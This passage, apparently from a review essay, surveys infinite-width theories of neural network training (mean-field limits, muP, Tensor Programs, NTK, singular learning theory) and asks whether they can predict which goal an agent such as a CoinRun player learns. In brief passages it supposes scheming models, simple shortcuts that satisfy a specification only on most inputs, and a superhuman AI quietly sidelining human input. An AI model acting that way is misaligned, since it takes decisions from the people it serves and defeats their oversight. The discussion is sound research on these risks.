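up to a factor that sets the speed. The error depends on ρ in a simple bowl-shaped way, but neurons cannot jump from one region to another, which is why it takes a separate proof to show that training reaches the bottom of the bowl.

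Mei and colleagues prove that the density equation describes stochastic gradient descent well if the number of neurons, N, is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, D, and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. N does not have to grow exponentially with D, as it would if the neurons had to fill the space of possible weights. The proof assumes that training never uses an example twice, which is roughly true when data are plentiful.

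In one test, a network had to tell apart two clouds of points with the same center in 40 dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 1.8 in each direction and the other with 0.2. Because the task looks the same from every direction, so does the density of weight vectors, and the equation reduces to one for their lengths. With 800 neurons, the measured lengths closely followed the numerical solution throughout training. This simplification works only in the limit, because no finite set of weight vectors looks the same after every rotation. Mei and colleagues stress that such examples are not realistic.

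Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, write the same limit as an equation for the network's output. The equation has the same form as the one for lazy training, except that the kernel is an average over the neurons' current state, so it changes as they move. With N neurons, the output differs from the limit by an amount of order 1/√N, and under certain conditions the difference shrinks to order 1/N late in training. For 10,000 neurons, these are roughly 1% and 0.01%, up to constants that depend on the task. In their experiments, with up to 25 input dimensions, the error shrank with width as predicted.

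The limit is also deterministic, even though the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove that as N grows, any handful of neurons become statistically independent of one another and the network approaches a single function. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and plotted the distribution of the weights leading to the output. It was nearly identical at widths of 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000.

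Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove convergence to the same kind of limit for a wider class of loss functions. They also found that training a modest number of neurons worked far better than training only the outgoing weights of a very large fixed set. Sernau's argument that a frozen layer can represent everything a trained one can is compatible with this result, but it gives little indication of how many frozen neurons one would need.

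### Scaling rules for deep networks

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron is a point in a space whose dimension stays fixed as the network widens. In a deep network, a neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each neuron in the first, so the dimension of its space grows with the first layer's width. Each of those weights also belongs to a first-layer neuron. In *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sirignano and Spiliopoulos describe extending the mean-field limit to deep networks as far from straightforward. Their limit follows representative paths of weights from the input to the output.

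Several early proposals averaged at every layer, with middle weights starting at about 1/N. But a sum of N random terms of that size is only about 1/√N, so every neuron in the next layer receives almost no input, and training leaves the network stuck at its starting point. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) keep the usual starting size of 1/√N in the middle layers, which gives each neuron a different random total of about one.

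Yang and Hu consider a family of scaling rules. For each layer, a rule specifies three things as powers of the network's width N: a fixed multiplier on the weights, the size of the random starting weights, and the learning rate, which all layers share. Different multipliers in effect give the layers different learning rates. Some rules make training blow up as the network widens, and under others training leaves the network's output unchanged. Yang and Hu prove that under each remaining rule, in the infinite-width limit, either the activations in the last hidden layer change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

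Under the default rule in common software, a network of width N ends up with a fixed kernel as N goes to infinity. The output weights start at about 1/√N, and every layer has the same learning rate. In one step, each output weight changes by the learning rate times its neuron's activation, so the N changes together move the output by about N times the learning rate. The learning rate therefore has to shrink like 1/N to keep the change in output from growing with width. A neuron in the last hidden layer receives a training signal of about 1/√N, the size of its output weight. Each of its N incoming weights then changes by about (1/N) × (1/√N), and together they move the neuron's activation by about 1/√N, which is 1% at a width of 10,000 and zero in the limit.

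To let the features move, the output weights have to be smaller. If each of N features moves by about one in the direction that helps, and each output weight has size v, the output moves by about Nv, so v can be no larger than about 1/N. The maximal update parametrization, muP, starts from this and sets the other layers so that each moves as much as stability allows. For plain gradient descent with a base learning rate η, it amounts to the following:

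| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate | Change in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | about 1 | η × N | about 1 |
| Between hidden layers | about 1/√N | η | about 1/N |
| Last hidden layer to output | about 1/N | η/N | about 1/N |

In the middle row, the changes are much smaller than the starting weights, but they affect a neuron's activation just as much because they are coordinated. At a width of 10,000, a middle weight starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001. The neuron's 10,000 starting weights have random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel and add up to only about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The coordinated changes don't cancel, so they add up to about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

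With one hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the mean-field rule. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. With these optimizers, the fixed-kernel limits become a nonlinear version of kernel training, but pretraining is still not useful in them. Modern language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, so this is a strong reason to prefer limits with feature learning.

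However, the classification does not determine which limit a given finite network resembles. A network of width 1,000 trained with the default rule learns features, even though that rule leads to a fixed kernel at infinite width. Defenders of the feature-learning view have to choose the limit that best resembles the network, and the argument for muP is that features move by comparable amounts in the network and in the muP limit.

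Yang and Hu calculate these limits with a technique called Tensor Programs. They write the entire training run, including every forward and backward pass, as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron separately. In a very wide network, the activations in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution at every point in training. Their Master Theorem derives the distribution after each operation from the earlier distributions, and accounts for the backward pass reusing the forward pass's matrices. The method needs only mild smoothness conditions, and they say it applies to practically any architecture, including transformers. It covers training runs whose number of steps doesn't grow with the width.

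They calculated the limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. As width increased, the representations of American cities and states separated into two groups, and scores on word analogies rose toward the infinite network's score. St-Arnaud and colleagues criticized the lazy half of this experiment because the network has no nonlinearity. Their criticism affects the comparison with the NTK, but not the finding that finite networks approached the limit with feature learning as they widened. Because the network is simple, though, the finding is weaker evidence about transformers.

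### Equations for kernels that evolve

Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan describe deep feature learning in a form closer to the kernel view in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). Their approach, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered materials and describes what remains after averaging over the random starting weights.

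Two kinds of kernel remain for each layer. The feature kernel is

Φ(x, t; x′, s) = average over neurons of σ(h(x, t)) × σ(h(x′, s))

where h(x, t) is the total that a neuron receives for input x at training time t. It measures how similarly the layer responds to x at one time and x′ at another. The gradient kernel G is the same average for the backward signals, which measure how much the output would respond to a small change in each neuron. There is also a correction for the matrices that the two passes share.

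We have to solve the equations iteratively. We guess the kernels, use them to generate the random inputs to a typical neuron, and follow that neuron through training. Averaging over many such neurons gives new kernels, and we repeat the process until the kernels we put in match the ones that come out. At each moment, the tangent kernel Θ is the sum over layers of each layer's G times the feature kernel of the layer below, and the output changes according to the same equation as in lazy training. If the features stop moving, the kernels stay constant and the theory reduces to the NTK.

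A kernel can describe learned features if it changes during training, which answers part of the objection that kernels cannot describe them. But computing such a kernel takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 time steps, there are a million combinations of example and time, and each layer's feature kernel has an entry for every pair of combinations, or 10¹² entries. Solving a theory that is exact at infinite width can therefore take more computation than training the finite network it describes.

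### Finite networks as approximations

Results about infinite networks matter for real systems only if finite networks behave similarly. The Discretization Hypothesis, named by Simon and colleagues, is that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They say many theorists believe this without stating it. They compare it to solving a differential equation numerically. To calculate how heat spreads through a metal bar, an engineer divides the bar into short segments, and shorter segments give a more accurate answer but require more computation. Under this hypothesis, neurons and layers correspond to the segments, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size may work in a similar way.

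Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis means that being finite typically makes a network perform worse but saves data, memory and computation. It would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. If narrow networks generalized better on some task because they could not store every example, for instance, the hypothesis would survive as long as a penalty on large weights gave an infinite network the same advantage. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and they list it among the field's open problems. Huang and Deng also treat the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier beyond the idealized limits.

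The hypothesis concerns performance, so even if it is true, it is too weak to answer questions about goals. Those questions require agreement on every input, including inputs that never came up in training.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind. They study Bayesian learning in networks of fixed depth that take strings of d bits as input, with random weights under mean-field scaling as the prior. They measure a target function's complexity by how rarely a random network computes it to a given accuracy. At width N this probability shrinks like e^(−Ns), where s is called the reduced entropy. If s is 2, for example, a random network of width 100 reaches that accuracy with a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Arguments that count schemers and non-schemers require a measure like this.

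According to the theorem, the infinitely wide learner can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when a learner of polynomial width can, and exactly when some network of polynomial size computes the target. The two kinds of limit differ on parity. A small network can compute parity, so the mean-field learner can learn it from polynomially many examples, but lazy networks need more than any polynomial number.

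To go from infinite to finite width, the proof picks a polynomial number of neurons from the infinite network, keeps their behaviour in the few directions that the data shaped, and replaces their behaviour in all other directions with fresh random noise. This network matches the infinite one to within a small error on every input at once. To go the other way, the proof copies each neuron of a small network many times, with slight noise, and shows that random weights produce such a network often enough for s to be small.

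A theory of goals requires agreement on every input, but the theorem shows only that some finite network agrees with the infinite one, and ordinary training might find a different network. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training algorithms reach the Bayesian solution or that the widths involved are practical. For example, gradient descent could fail to find a parity function that the Bayesian learner would favour. The theorem does remove the worry that an infinite supply of neurons might let the mean-field limit learn things no reasonably sized network could.

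### Features derived from the task

In the mean-field description, each neuron responds only to the average of all the others. This is easy to test by training a new neuron against a fixed, already trained network. If the description is right, the new neuron should end up with weights like those of the existing neurons.

Researchers tried this in 2026 with a two-layer network that had two-dimensional inputs and unlimited training data. Each first-layer neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane, and after training the points formed a cloverleaf. The researchers then froze the network and trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each starting from random weights and learning from what the frozen network still got wrong. Together the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network made from them had a very similar loss to the original. When the researchers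 repeated this with a frozen network closer to the lazy regime, the new neurons failed to match that network.

So the description is self-consistent in this case, and the cloverleaf depends on the task and the scaling rule rather than on neurons coordinating with particular partners. But the frozen network came from ordinary training, so the experiment confirms only that a trained network is consistent with the theory. Predicting the cloverleaf would require deriving it without training the network first.

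Theorists have done this for modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers m and n below a prime P and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by P. This task is the standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones poorly, and then, often much later, begins to generalize quite suddenly.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study a two-layer network in which each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The input has 2P entries, with a 1 marking m in the first half and a 1 marking n in the second. Each possible answer p has its own output, with a target of 1 − 1/P for the right answer and −1/P for every other. They train the network with noise and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, until the distribution of weights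 stops changing and equals a Bayesian posterior.

In the mean-field limit, the neurons become independent, and the probability of a neuron having incoming weights w is proportional to e^(−S(w)), where

S(w) = (cost of the size of w) − (reward for correlating with the remaining error)

The remaining error depends on the outputs, which come from kernel regression with a kernel averaged over the neurons, and the neurons depend on the remaining error. As before, this is a loop, and for most tasks it has too many unknowns to solve. But modular addition stays the same under many rearrangements, such as adding 1 to both m and p. By symmetry, the average remaining error must be a scaled-down copy of the target, so the only unknown is the scale.

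The neurons that earn the reward are waves. Suppose that a neuron's weight for m is cos(2πkm/P) and its weight for n is cos(2πkn/P), for some whole number k. Squaring their sum produces the product of the two cosines, and

cos(2πkm/P) × cos(2πkn/P) = ½ cos(2πk(m + n)/P) + ½ cos(2πk(m − n)/P)

The first term depends only on m + n modulo P. The second term cancels when we add up neurons whose waves are shifted by different amounts. For each possible answer p, the output weights can then form cos(2πk(m + n − p)/P). Summing this over k from 1 to P − 1 gives P − 1 if p is the right answer and −1 if it is not, which is P times the target. Researchers had earlier found these waves, called Fourier features, by taking trained networks apart, and here they follow from the task, the architecture and the scaling rule.

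The theory also explains why the features appear abruptly. The penalty on a wave grows with the square of its weights, but the benefit grows with the fourth power, because the neuron squares its input and the benefit depends on the square of the neuron's output. A wave at half its full size therefore has a quarter of the penalty but only a sixteenth of the benefit. For small waves the penalty outweighs the benefit, so every neuron stays near zero until a large wave becomes as favourable as none.

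This is how a first-order phase transition works, and Rubin and colleagues compare it to water vapour condensing. At first, all the neurons fluctuate around zero, and the network is continuous with the Gaussian process of the kernel view. In the mixed phase that follows, some neurons have specialized and the rest have not, like droplets in vapour. As more neurons specialize, the remaining error falls and so does the benefit of specializing, so the two states stay in balance for a while. With enough data, all the neurons specialize.

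For their other task, in which a network learns a cubic function of one direction in its input, they give the transition point explicitly. It depends on the combination

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is now the number of training examples, d the input dimension, σ² the noise, and σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. In their main example the transition comes at u of about 30.2. Doubling the amount of data quadruples u, so a network four times as wide needs twice as much data to reach the transition if nothing else changes. The measured distribution of neurons closely matched the theory on both sides of it.

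Rubin and colleagues' result covers only part of what people usually call grokking. They replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible data, which they note removes the gap between training and test performance from their equations. They derive when the useful features appear, and experiments with finite datasets show that the gap closes as these features appear. They also treat grokking as a change that occurs as the amount of data, noise or width varies, and they do not predict how long a training run would take. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) presents their account alongside several rivals, one of which likens grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, and argues that delayed generalization alone does not establish what kind of transition is involved.

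*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar theory, which treats neurons as independent, to networks of finite width. In one test, a network of 512 neurons was trained to compute the parity of a few bits in a longer string. The theory roughly predicted how much data the network needed before it began to learn features, but after that point the network improved much faster than predicted.

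Göring and colleagues traced the difference to a self-reinforcing process. A neuron that starts with slightly larger weights on the relevant bits receives larger updates, so it aligns further. This reduces the error that the other neurons learn from, and weight decay then keeps their weights small. When they let the typical size of the weights in the theory adjust separately for each input bit, the theory matched the measured learning curves. The effect it had left out matters a great deal for predicting goals, because it determined which parts of the input the network came to rely on.

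### From an algorithm to a goal

In modular addition, once we know the algorithm we know everything the network will do, because it covers all P² possible inputs. We therefore can't test the network in a new situation, as we can by moving the coin. Trained networks can also get the same answers by at least two different trigonometric procedures. A goal in the sense used here depends on behaviour in new situations, so a derivation of one would have to extend to inputs the training data don't cover.

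The mean-field limit does provide outputs for such inputs. Once we know the density of neurons at the end of training, we can calculate f(x) for any x, including a screen on which the coin is in an unusual place. The best argument for using the feature-learning view to study goals is that it yields a whole function, as kernel regression does, but with features learned in training rather than set at random.

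To do this for the CoinRun agent, we would first need a mathematical description of the screens, in which coins and end walls always appear together but look different. Rubin and colleagues knew the structure of their task completely, and its symmetry left them with one unknown. A video game has no comparable symmetry. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the main things still missing. Without one, we could only solve the equations numerically on real screens, which would take an amount of computation similar to the estimate above.

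The equations would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which has no fixed set of examples. This is as much a problem for them as it is for kernel regression. Yang and Hu say their technique extends to reinforcement learning but do not carry this out. For a language model, the equations would have to start from pretrained neurons instead of random ones. Nothing in the mathematics rules that out, but someone would have to describe those neurons in a form the equations can use.

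Even a complete solution would be a list of outputs. To infer a goal from it, we would have to let the predicted agent act in changed environments and see what it reliably brings about. This would be easy if the theory showed that the agent's action depended on the direction of the nearest wall. But if the theory gave only a density over millions of weights, it would be little more help than the trained network itself, on which we can already run the same test. Simon and colleagues place goals at the level of a model's psychology, the level farthest from their theory, and expect the study of a network's internal mechanisms to connect the two.

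That suggests a more modest use for limits, which is to supply hypotheses about an agent's goal that researchers would still have to test in the finite network. In modular addition, people found the Fourier features by examining trained networks, and the theoretical derivation came later. For an agent, the theory could come first. A simplified limit might show that, given certain training levels, neurons that respond to walls form before neurons that respond to coins, and researchers could then look for both kinds in the real agent.

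## The case that width limits leave out what decides a goal

Sceptics doubt that even this modest use of width limits will achieve much. They argue that the limits describe a network at the wrong level, take the structure of the training data for granted, remove a shortage of neurons that constrains real networks, and let the wrong quantity grow.

### Averages and algorithms

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would describe training through coarse statistics, such as the loss, and predict what happens on average. But an agent's goal depends on the particular procedure it runs internally, which determines where it goes when the coin moves. Two agents with the same loss curve can run different procedures.

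In April 2026, *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this complaint against their paper. The reviewer wrote that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one. The reviewer also found few practical results. The main exception is that under muP the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a network widens, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The reviewer noted that even this rule can be found through experiments or a simple toy model.

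A few days later the reviewer partly retracted this judgement. Most of the reviewer's pessimism about infinite width had come from the NTK, and further reading showed that results in the mean-field and Tensor Programs work build on one another and that experiments had confirmed their predictions. But the reviewer still thought that a theory of which particular features a network learns was far from established, so the retraction doesn't answer the complaint about level.

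Simon and colleagues reply by comparing their theory, learning mechanics, to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals to psychology. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle by itself what the parts of a network mean. But they expect it to help interpretability researchers, who look for mechanisms inside trained networks, by explaining how mechanisms form and by testing working assumptions, such as that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. On this view, interpretability researchers would determine whether an agent seeks the coin, and width limits would at most help them judge whether to trust their method.

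A bolder reply is that "no hope" is already false for modular addition, where the mean-field limit yields the algorithm. In *Generalization and infinite width*, a post about his paper with Hänni, Dmitry Vaintrob explains that this surprises people because they hear that neurons in the limit are independent and conclude that they cannot work together as parts of one algorithm. He suggests thinking of each neuron as having a job from a finite list. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is then a random number whose distribution depends only on their two jobs. Neurons with the same job are interchangeable, but the jobs can fit together like the gates of a circuit.

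Suppose a network has to compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Some neurons can detect whether at least one bit is 1, others can detect whether both are, and neurons in the next layer can subtract the second signal from the first. An infinitely wide network can run the same procedure with infinitely many neurons for each step, so a theory of averages over neurons can describe an algorithm.

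The guarantees in Vaintrob and Hänni's paper weaken so quickly with depth that Vaintrob considers them potentially practical only for networks of two or three layers. For deep networks, the objection about level still holds in practice, mainly because nobody can solve the equations for the algorithms these networks learn.

### What the data contribute

Even if someone could solve the equations for the infinite-width limit, the solution would still depend on the training data, which some researchers think determine most of a model's goals. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives two reasons for this view. Training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, and different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar internal representations.

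Hoogland adds that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques applied to different data. Pretraining and instruction tuning both train a model to predict the next word, the first on internet text and the second on examples of helpful answers. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason when an automatic checker scores its mathematics, and to behave as people like when the training uses human preferences.

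*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Some of these patterns could be dangerous even though nobody chose to teach them. For example, a superhuman AI might learn from its data that people are comparatively bad at making decisions. It could then sideline human input without openly contradicting anyone.

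The mathematics of width is little help in predicting such a result, because the kernel regression formula starts from a list of inputs and labels that we have to supply. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* drew a comparison to materials science, where behaving like a gas is a very general property, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. If goals depend on details in a similar way, a theory that works for any dataset will miss them.

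The commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method can generalize well on arbitrary data, so a successful method must exploit structure that real data share. The reviewer replied that the theorems also imply that the learner needs a suitable inductive bias, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data. The multiple-choice experiment by Mishra and colleagues supports the reviewer, because ten models trained on the same questions did not all learn to pick option A. A defender of the data-centred view could attribute this to differences in the models' earlier training, which the experiment did not control for.

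Hoogland's point about similar representations is also open to doubt. Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent similarity depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. Even if two agents represent coins and walls in the same way, one can act on the coins and the other on the walls.

Simon and colleagues answer that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The limits with feature learning can accommodate a theory of data, but their equations still need a short description of real data. Simon and colleagues suggest that networks may learn mostly from a small set of statistics, which could make that description manageable. CoinRun gives some reason for hope. Moving the coin in 2% of levels changed the agent's behaviour greatly, so the share of levels in which the coin is not at the wall is evidently one of the statistics that matter.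 Nobody has a list of such statistics for a language model trained on much of the internet.

### More features than neurons

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, and they call this superposition.

Two properties can share one neuron if they rarely occur together. Let f₁ and f₂ each be positive when its property is present and zero otherwise, and let the neuron hold h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer can recover f₁ as the positive part of h, and f₂ as the positive part of −h. This fails only when both properties are present, which happens for one input in 10,000 if each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a readout with a ReLU recovers two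 such features almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained.

Language models need to economize in this way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in at most a few thousand dimensions. A network with more features than dimensions has to drop some features or let them interfere. If coins and end walls always appear together, for instance, it might represent only one of them or merge the two. When the width goes to infinity while the data stay fixed, the network has room for every feature and no longer needs to do this. The limit might then contain separate features for coins and walls even if the real network does not.

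Liu and colleagues studied crowding in a toy model that compresses a list of features into a hidden layer of width m and is trained to reconstruct the list. One set of runs used 10,240 features. They controlled how much superposition the model used by changing the strength of weight decay. With little superposition, the model stored the most frequent features and left out the rest, so its loss depended on how common the omitted features were. With strong superposition, it stored all of them, and the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so doubling the width halves the interference between features.

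Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models. Apart from a constant that does not depend on model size, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the toy model's prediction. But they mention that the loss is also expected to scale as 1/m when the dataset is fixed and the model grows without bound. We therefore cannot tell from an exponent near 1 whether a network is short of room or close to its infinite-width limit.

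The final layer gives more direct evidence, because it has far more tokens with sizeable vectors than it has dimensions. However, Shi and colleagues caution that measurements of this layer do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Crowding may matter more for what a network computes than for what it stores. The number of rarely active features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit that sets a tighter limit on computing simple logical tasks, such as reporting which pairs of features are present together. If a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to compute any task in the family, it can produce only about m²/log m outputs. An agent that collects the coin unless a monster is in the way has to combine features, so the limit on computation is the relevant one. The theorem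 does not rule out smaller networks for individual tasks.

In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, an online introduction he wrote with Lauren Greenspan, Vaintrob replied to the worry about scarcity. A reader had asked how the theory could handle networks that have little space and rely on superposition, and he answered that mean-field predictions need far fewer neurons than one might expect. The output is a sum over neurons, so if a suitable distribution of neurons exists, the output of N neurons sampled from it is within about log(N)/√N of the distribution's output on almost all inputs. At N = 10,000 this is about 9%, up to a constant factor. When tasks are in superposition, he treats each as a separate mean-field system and adds a term for interference. He conceded that at small widths the usual theory no longer applies and needs heavy modification.

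In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob adds that crowding may push networks toward feature learning. Weight decay limits the total size of the weights. If a thousand small tasks have to share that total, each faces a much tighter limit than it would alone. In Bayesian learning, mean-field scaling differs from the scaling that gives a fixed kernel in having a tighter limit on weight size. Each task could therefore behave as if it were under mean-field scaling, even in a network with lazy scaling overall. *A tale of three theories*, another of his posts, works through a model of this kind, in which nearly independent components affect one another only through a noise term.

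For large models this remains a conjecture, and Vaintrob names a case where it would fail. Sometimes a mechanism depends on one neuron or a small group with no spare copies, as researchers have found in vision models. The standard infinite-width techniques assume that no neuron is that important. If an agent's choice between the coin and the wall depended on a few specialized neurons, the limit would not capture that mechanism.

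### Letting the data grow instead of the width

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory fixes the network's size and lets the number of training examples n go to infinity. It applies to models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a ReLU neuron's total input is never positive, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the output.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the probability of a setting of the weights after n training examples is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the best nearby value have almost no probability, so a region's probability depends on the volume of settings within about 1/n of that value. The volume within a tolerance ε shrinks like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss for a single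 weight w is w², a tolerance of 1/10,000 allows w to be as large as 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the same tolerance allows w to be as large as 0.1, and λ is 1/4.

Replacing ε with 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of a region of weights:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm, so a simple but inaccurate solution can win at first and lose later. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a loss of 0.01, and an exact one has λ = 50 and a loss of 0.

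| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 |
| 48,600 | 540 | 540 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 |

The simple solution is more probable than the exact one until about 48,600 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. If we ignore the smaller terms the formula leaves out, the simple solution is about 150 times as probable as the exact one at 48,000 examples, and the exact one is about 55 times as probable as the simple one at 49,000.

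Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer that good training data may not be enough for alignment. Human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a model that represents them accurately is likely to be complex. A shortcut that complies with the developers' specification on most inputs could be much simpler. Training might then settle on the shortcut, even if aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the data. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

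CoinRun is a harder case. With the coin always at the end of the level, the two candidate agents have the same loss, so the nL terms cancel. More levels of the same kind then make the agent with the lower λ more probable and never cause a switch. Moving the coin in a few levels creates a difference in loss, and with enough levels the coin-seeking agent should become more probable. This fits what Langosco and colleagues observed, but it explains the result after the fact. Nobody has calculated λ for the two agents, and the usual estimates of λ start from an already trained network. Like kernel regression, the formula assumes a fixed source of data, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a further challenge.

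The main objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, which need not end at the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an experiment in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the input. The models first approached a solution that worked on new problems and had a low estimated λ, then moved to one that relied on memorized problems and had a higher λ. More training steps thus had a similar effect to more examples in the formula. This is only one task, though, and the simpler solution was the one that generalized, so a low λ need not indicate a harmful shortcut.

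Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that SLT's predictions can be wrong to a first approximation even for Bayesian learners. One of his examples is modular addition, which the mean-field limit handles well. So it isn't clear that taking the number of examples to infinity is better than taking the width to infinity. Developers increase both, and which limit is more accurate depends on the number of examples relative to the width.

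Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised the same issue in a comment on a summary of the NTK. He said that the NTK's simplification does not hold for real networks, because the number of data points seems to be large relative to the width and taking many gradient steps is valuable in practice. He still thought alignment for the NTK was reasonable to study, but he did not see how to make more progress on it than on the general problem.

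Christiano took the NTK mainly as a reason to be careful with intuitions about networks building up structure slowly. In the lazy limit, everything is in some sense there from the start, and training only changes the weights slightly. Someone hoping to catch a dangerous goal while it is forming, for example, might find no stage at which it forms. He recommended checking that alignment methods at least work in this limit. He would regard a method that worked for the NTK but not for neural networks in general as suggestive, though he thought it unlikely to apply directly.

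## What the convergence theorems guarantee about the trained objective

A network's loss usually has many local minima, and gradient descent might stop at a bad one. Work on infinite-width limits has produced several theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a wide enough network avoids this and reaches the best possible value of its training objective. If only one goal were compatible with that value, we could infer from these theorems which goal a wide network learns.

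### Zero training loss in lazy networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons, whose output is divided by √N. Gradient descent trains the incoming weights on n examples with the squared-error loss. The inputs have length 1, the labels are bounded, and no two inputs are parallel. This last condition ensures that the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ above zero. For very small steps, they prove that

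sum of squared errors at time t ≤ exp(−λ₀t) × sum of squared errors at the start

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, if N is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The proof limits how much the kernel changes during training. At this width, no neuron moves far enough to switch on or off for many of the inputs, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2. The error, whatever its pattern across the examples, then shrinks at a rate of at least λ₀/2, and its square at a rate of at least λ₀. The width is impractical, since n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 examples, but Du and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would lower it.

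The theorem holds whatever the labels mean, even if they are chosen at random and so provide no information about new inputs.

### Global minima with feature learning

In the mean-field limit, training can stop when no existing neuron can move to correlate better with the remaining error, even though adding a neuron with different weights could still reduce the loss. Chizat and Bach found conditions that rule this out for networks with one hidden layer.

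One condition is that a neuron's output scales regularly with its weights, for example in proportion to its outgoing weight. The other is that the initial neurons are spread widely enough. For instance, all outgoing weights can start at zero if the incoming weights cover every possible value. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so their incoming weights continue to cover every value during training. If the network approached a suboptimal stopping point, some neurons would still correlate with the remaining error. Their outgoing weights would keep growing and move the network away from that point.

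Chizat and Bach conclude that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the loss is convex in the network's output and meets some technical conditions. They do not prove that training converges or say how long it takes, though they regard failure to converge as unexpected. For ReLU neurons, they have to rewrite the weights in a smoother form before the theorem applies. In a small experiment with ordinary ReLU neurons and labels generated by a 4-neuron network, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

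Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to fully connected networks of any depth under muP. Each training step changes the output weights by

−η × Σᵢ (error on example i) × (last-layer features of example i)

If two examples have identical features and errors of +1 and −1, their contributions to the gradient cancel, and the output weights stop moving even though neither example is fitted. When the examples' features are linearly independent, meaning that no example's features are a weighted sum of the others', the contributions cancel only if every error is zero.

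One convergence theorem shows that at infinite width the features stay linearly independent throughout training, even as they change substantially. If the weights stop changing, the network must therefore have fitted every example it would still be trained on. The proof requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU, and it assumes that certain coincidences among the inputs do not occur. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and whether the result extends to transformers is an open question.

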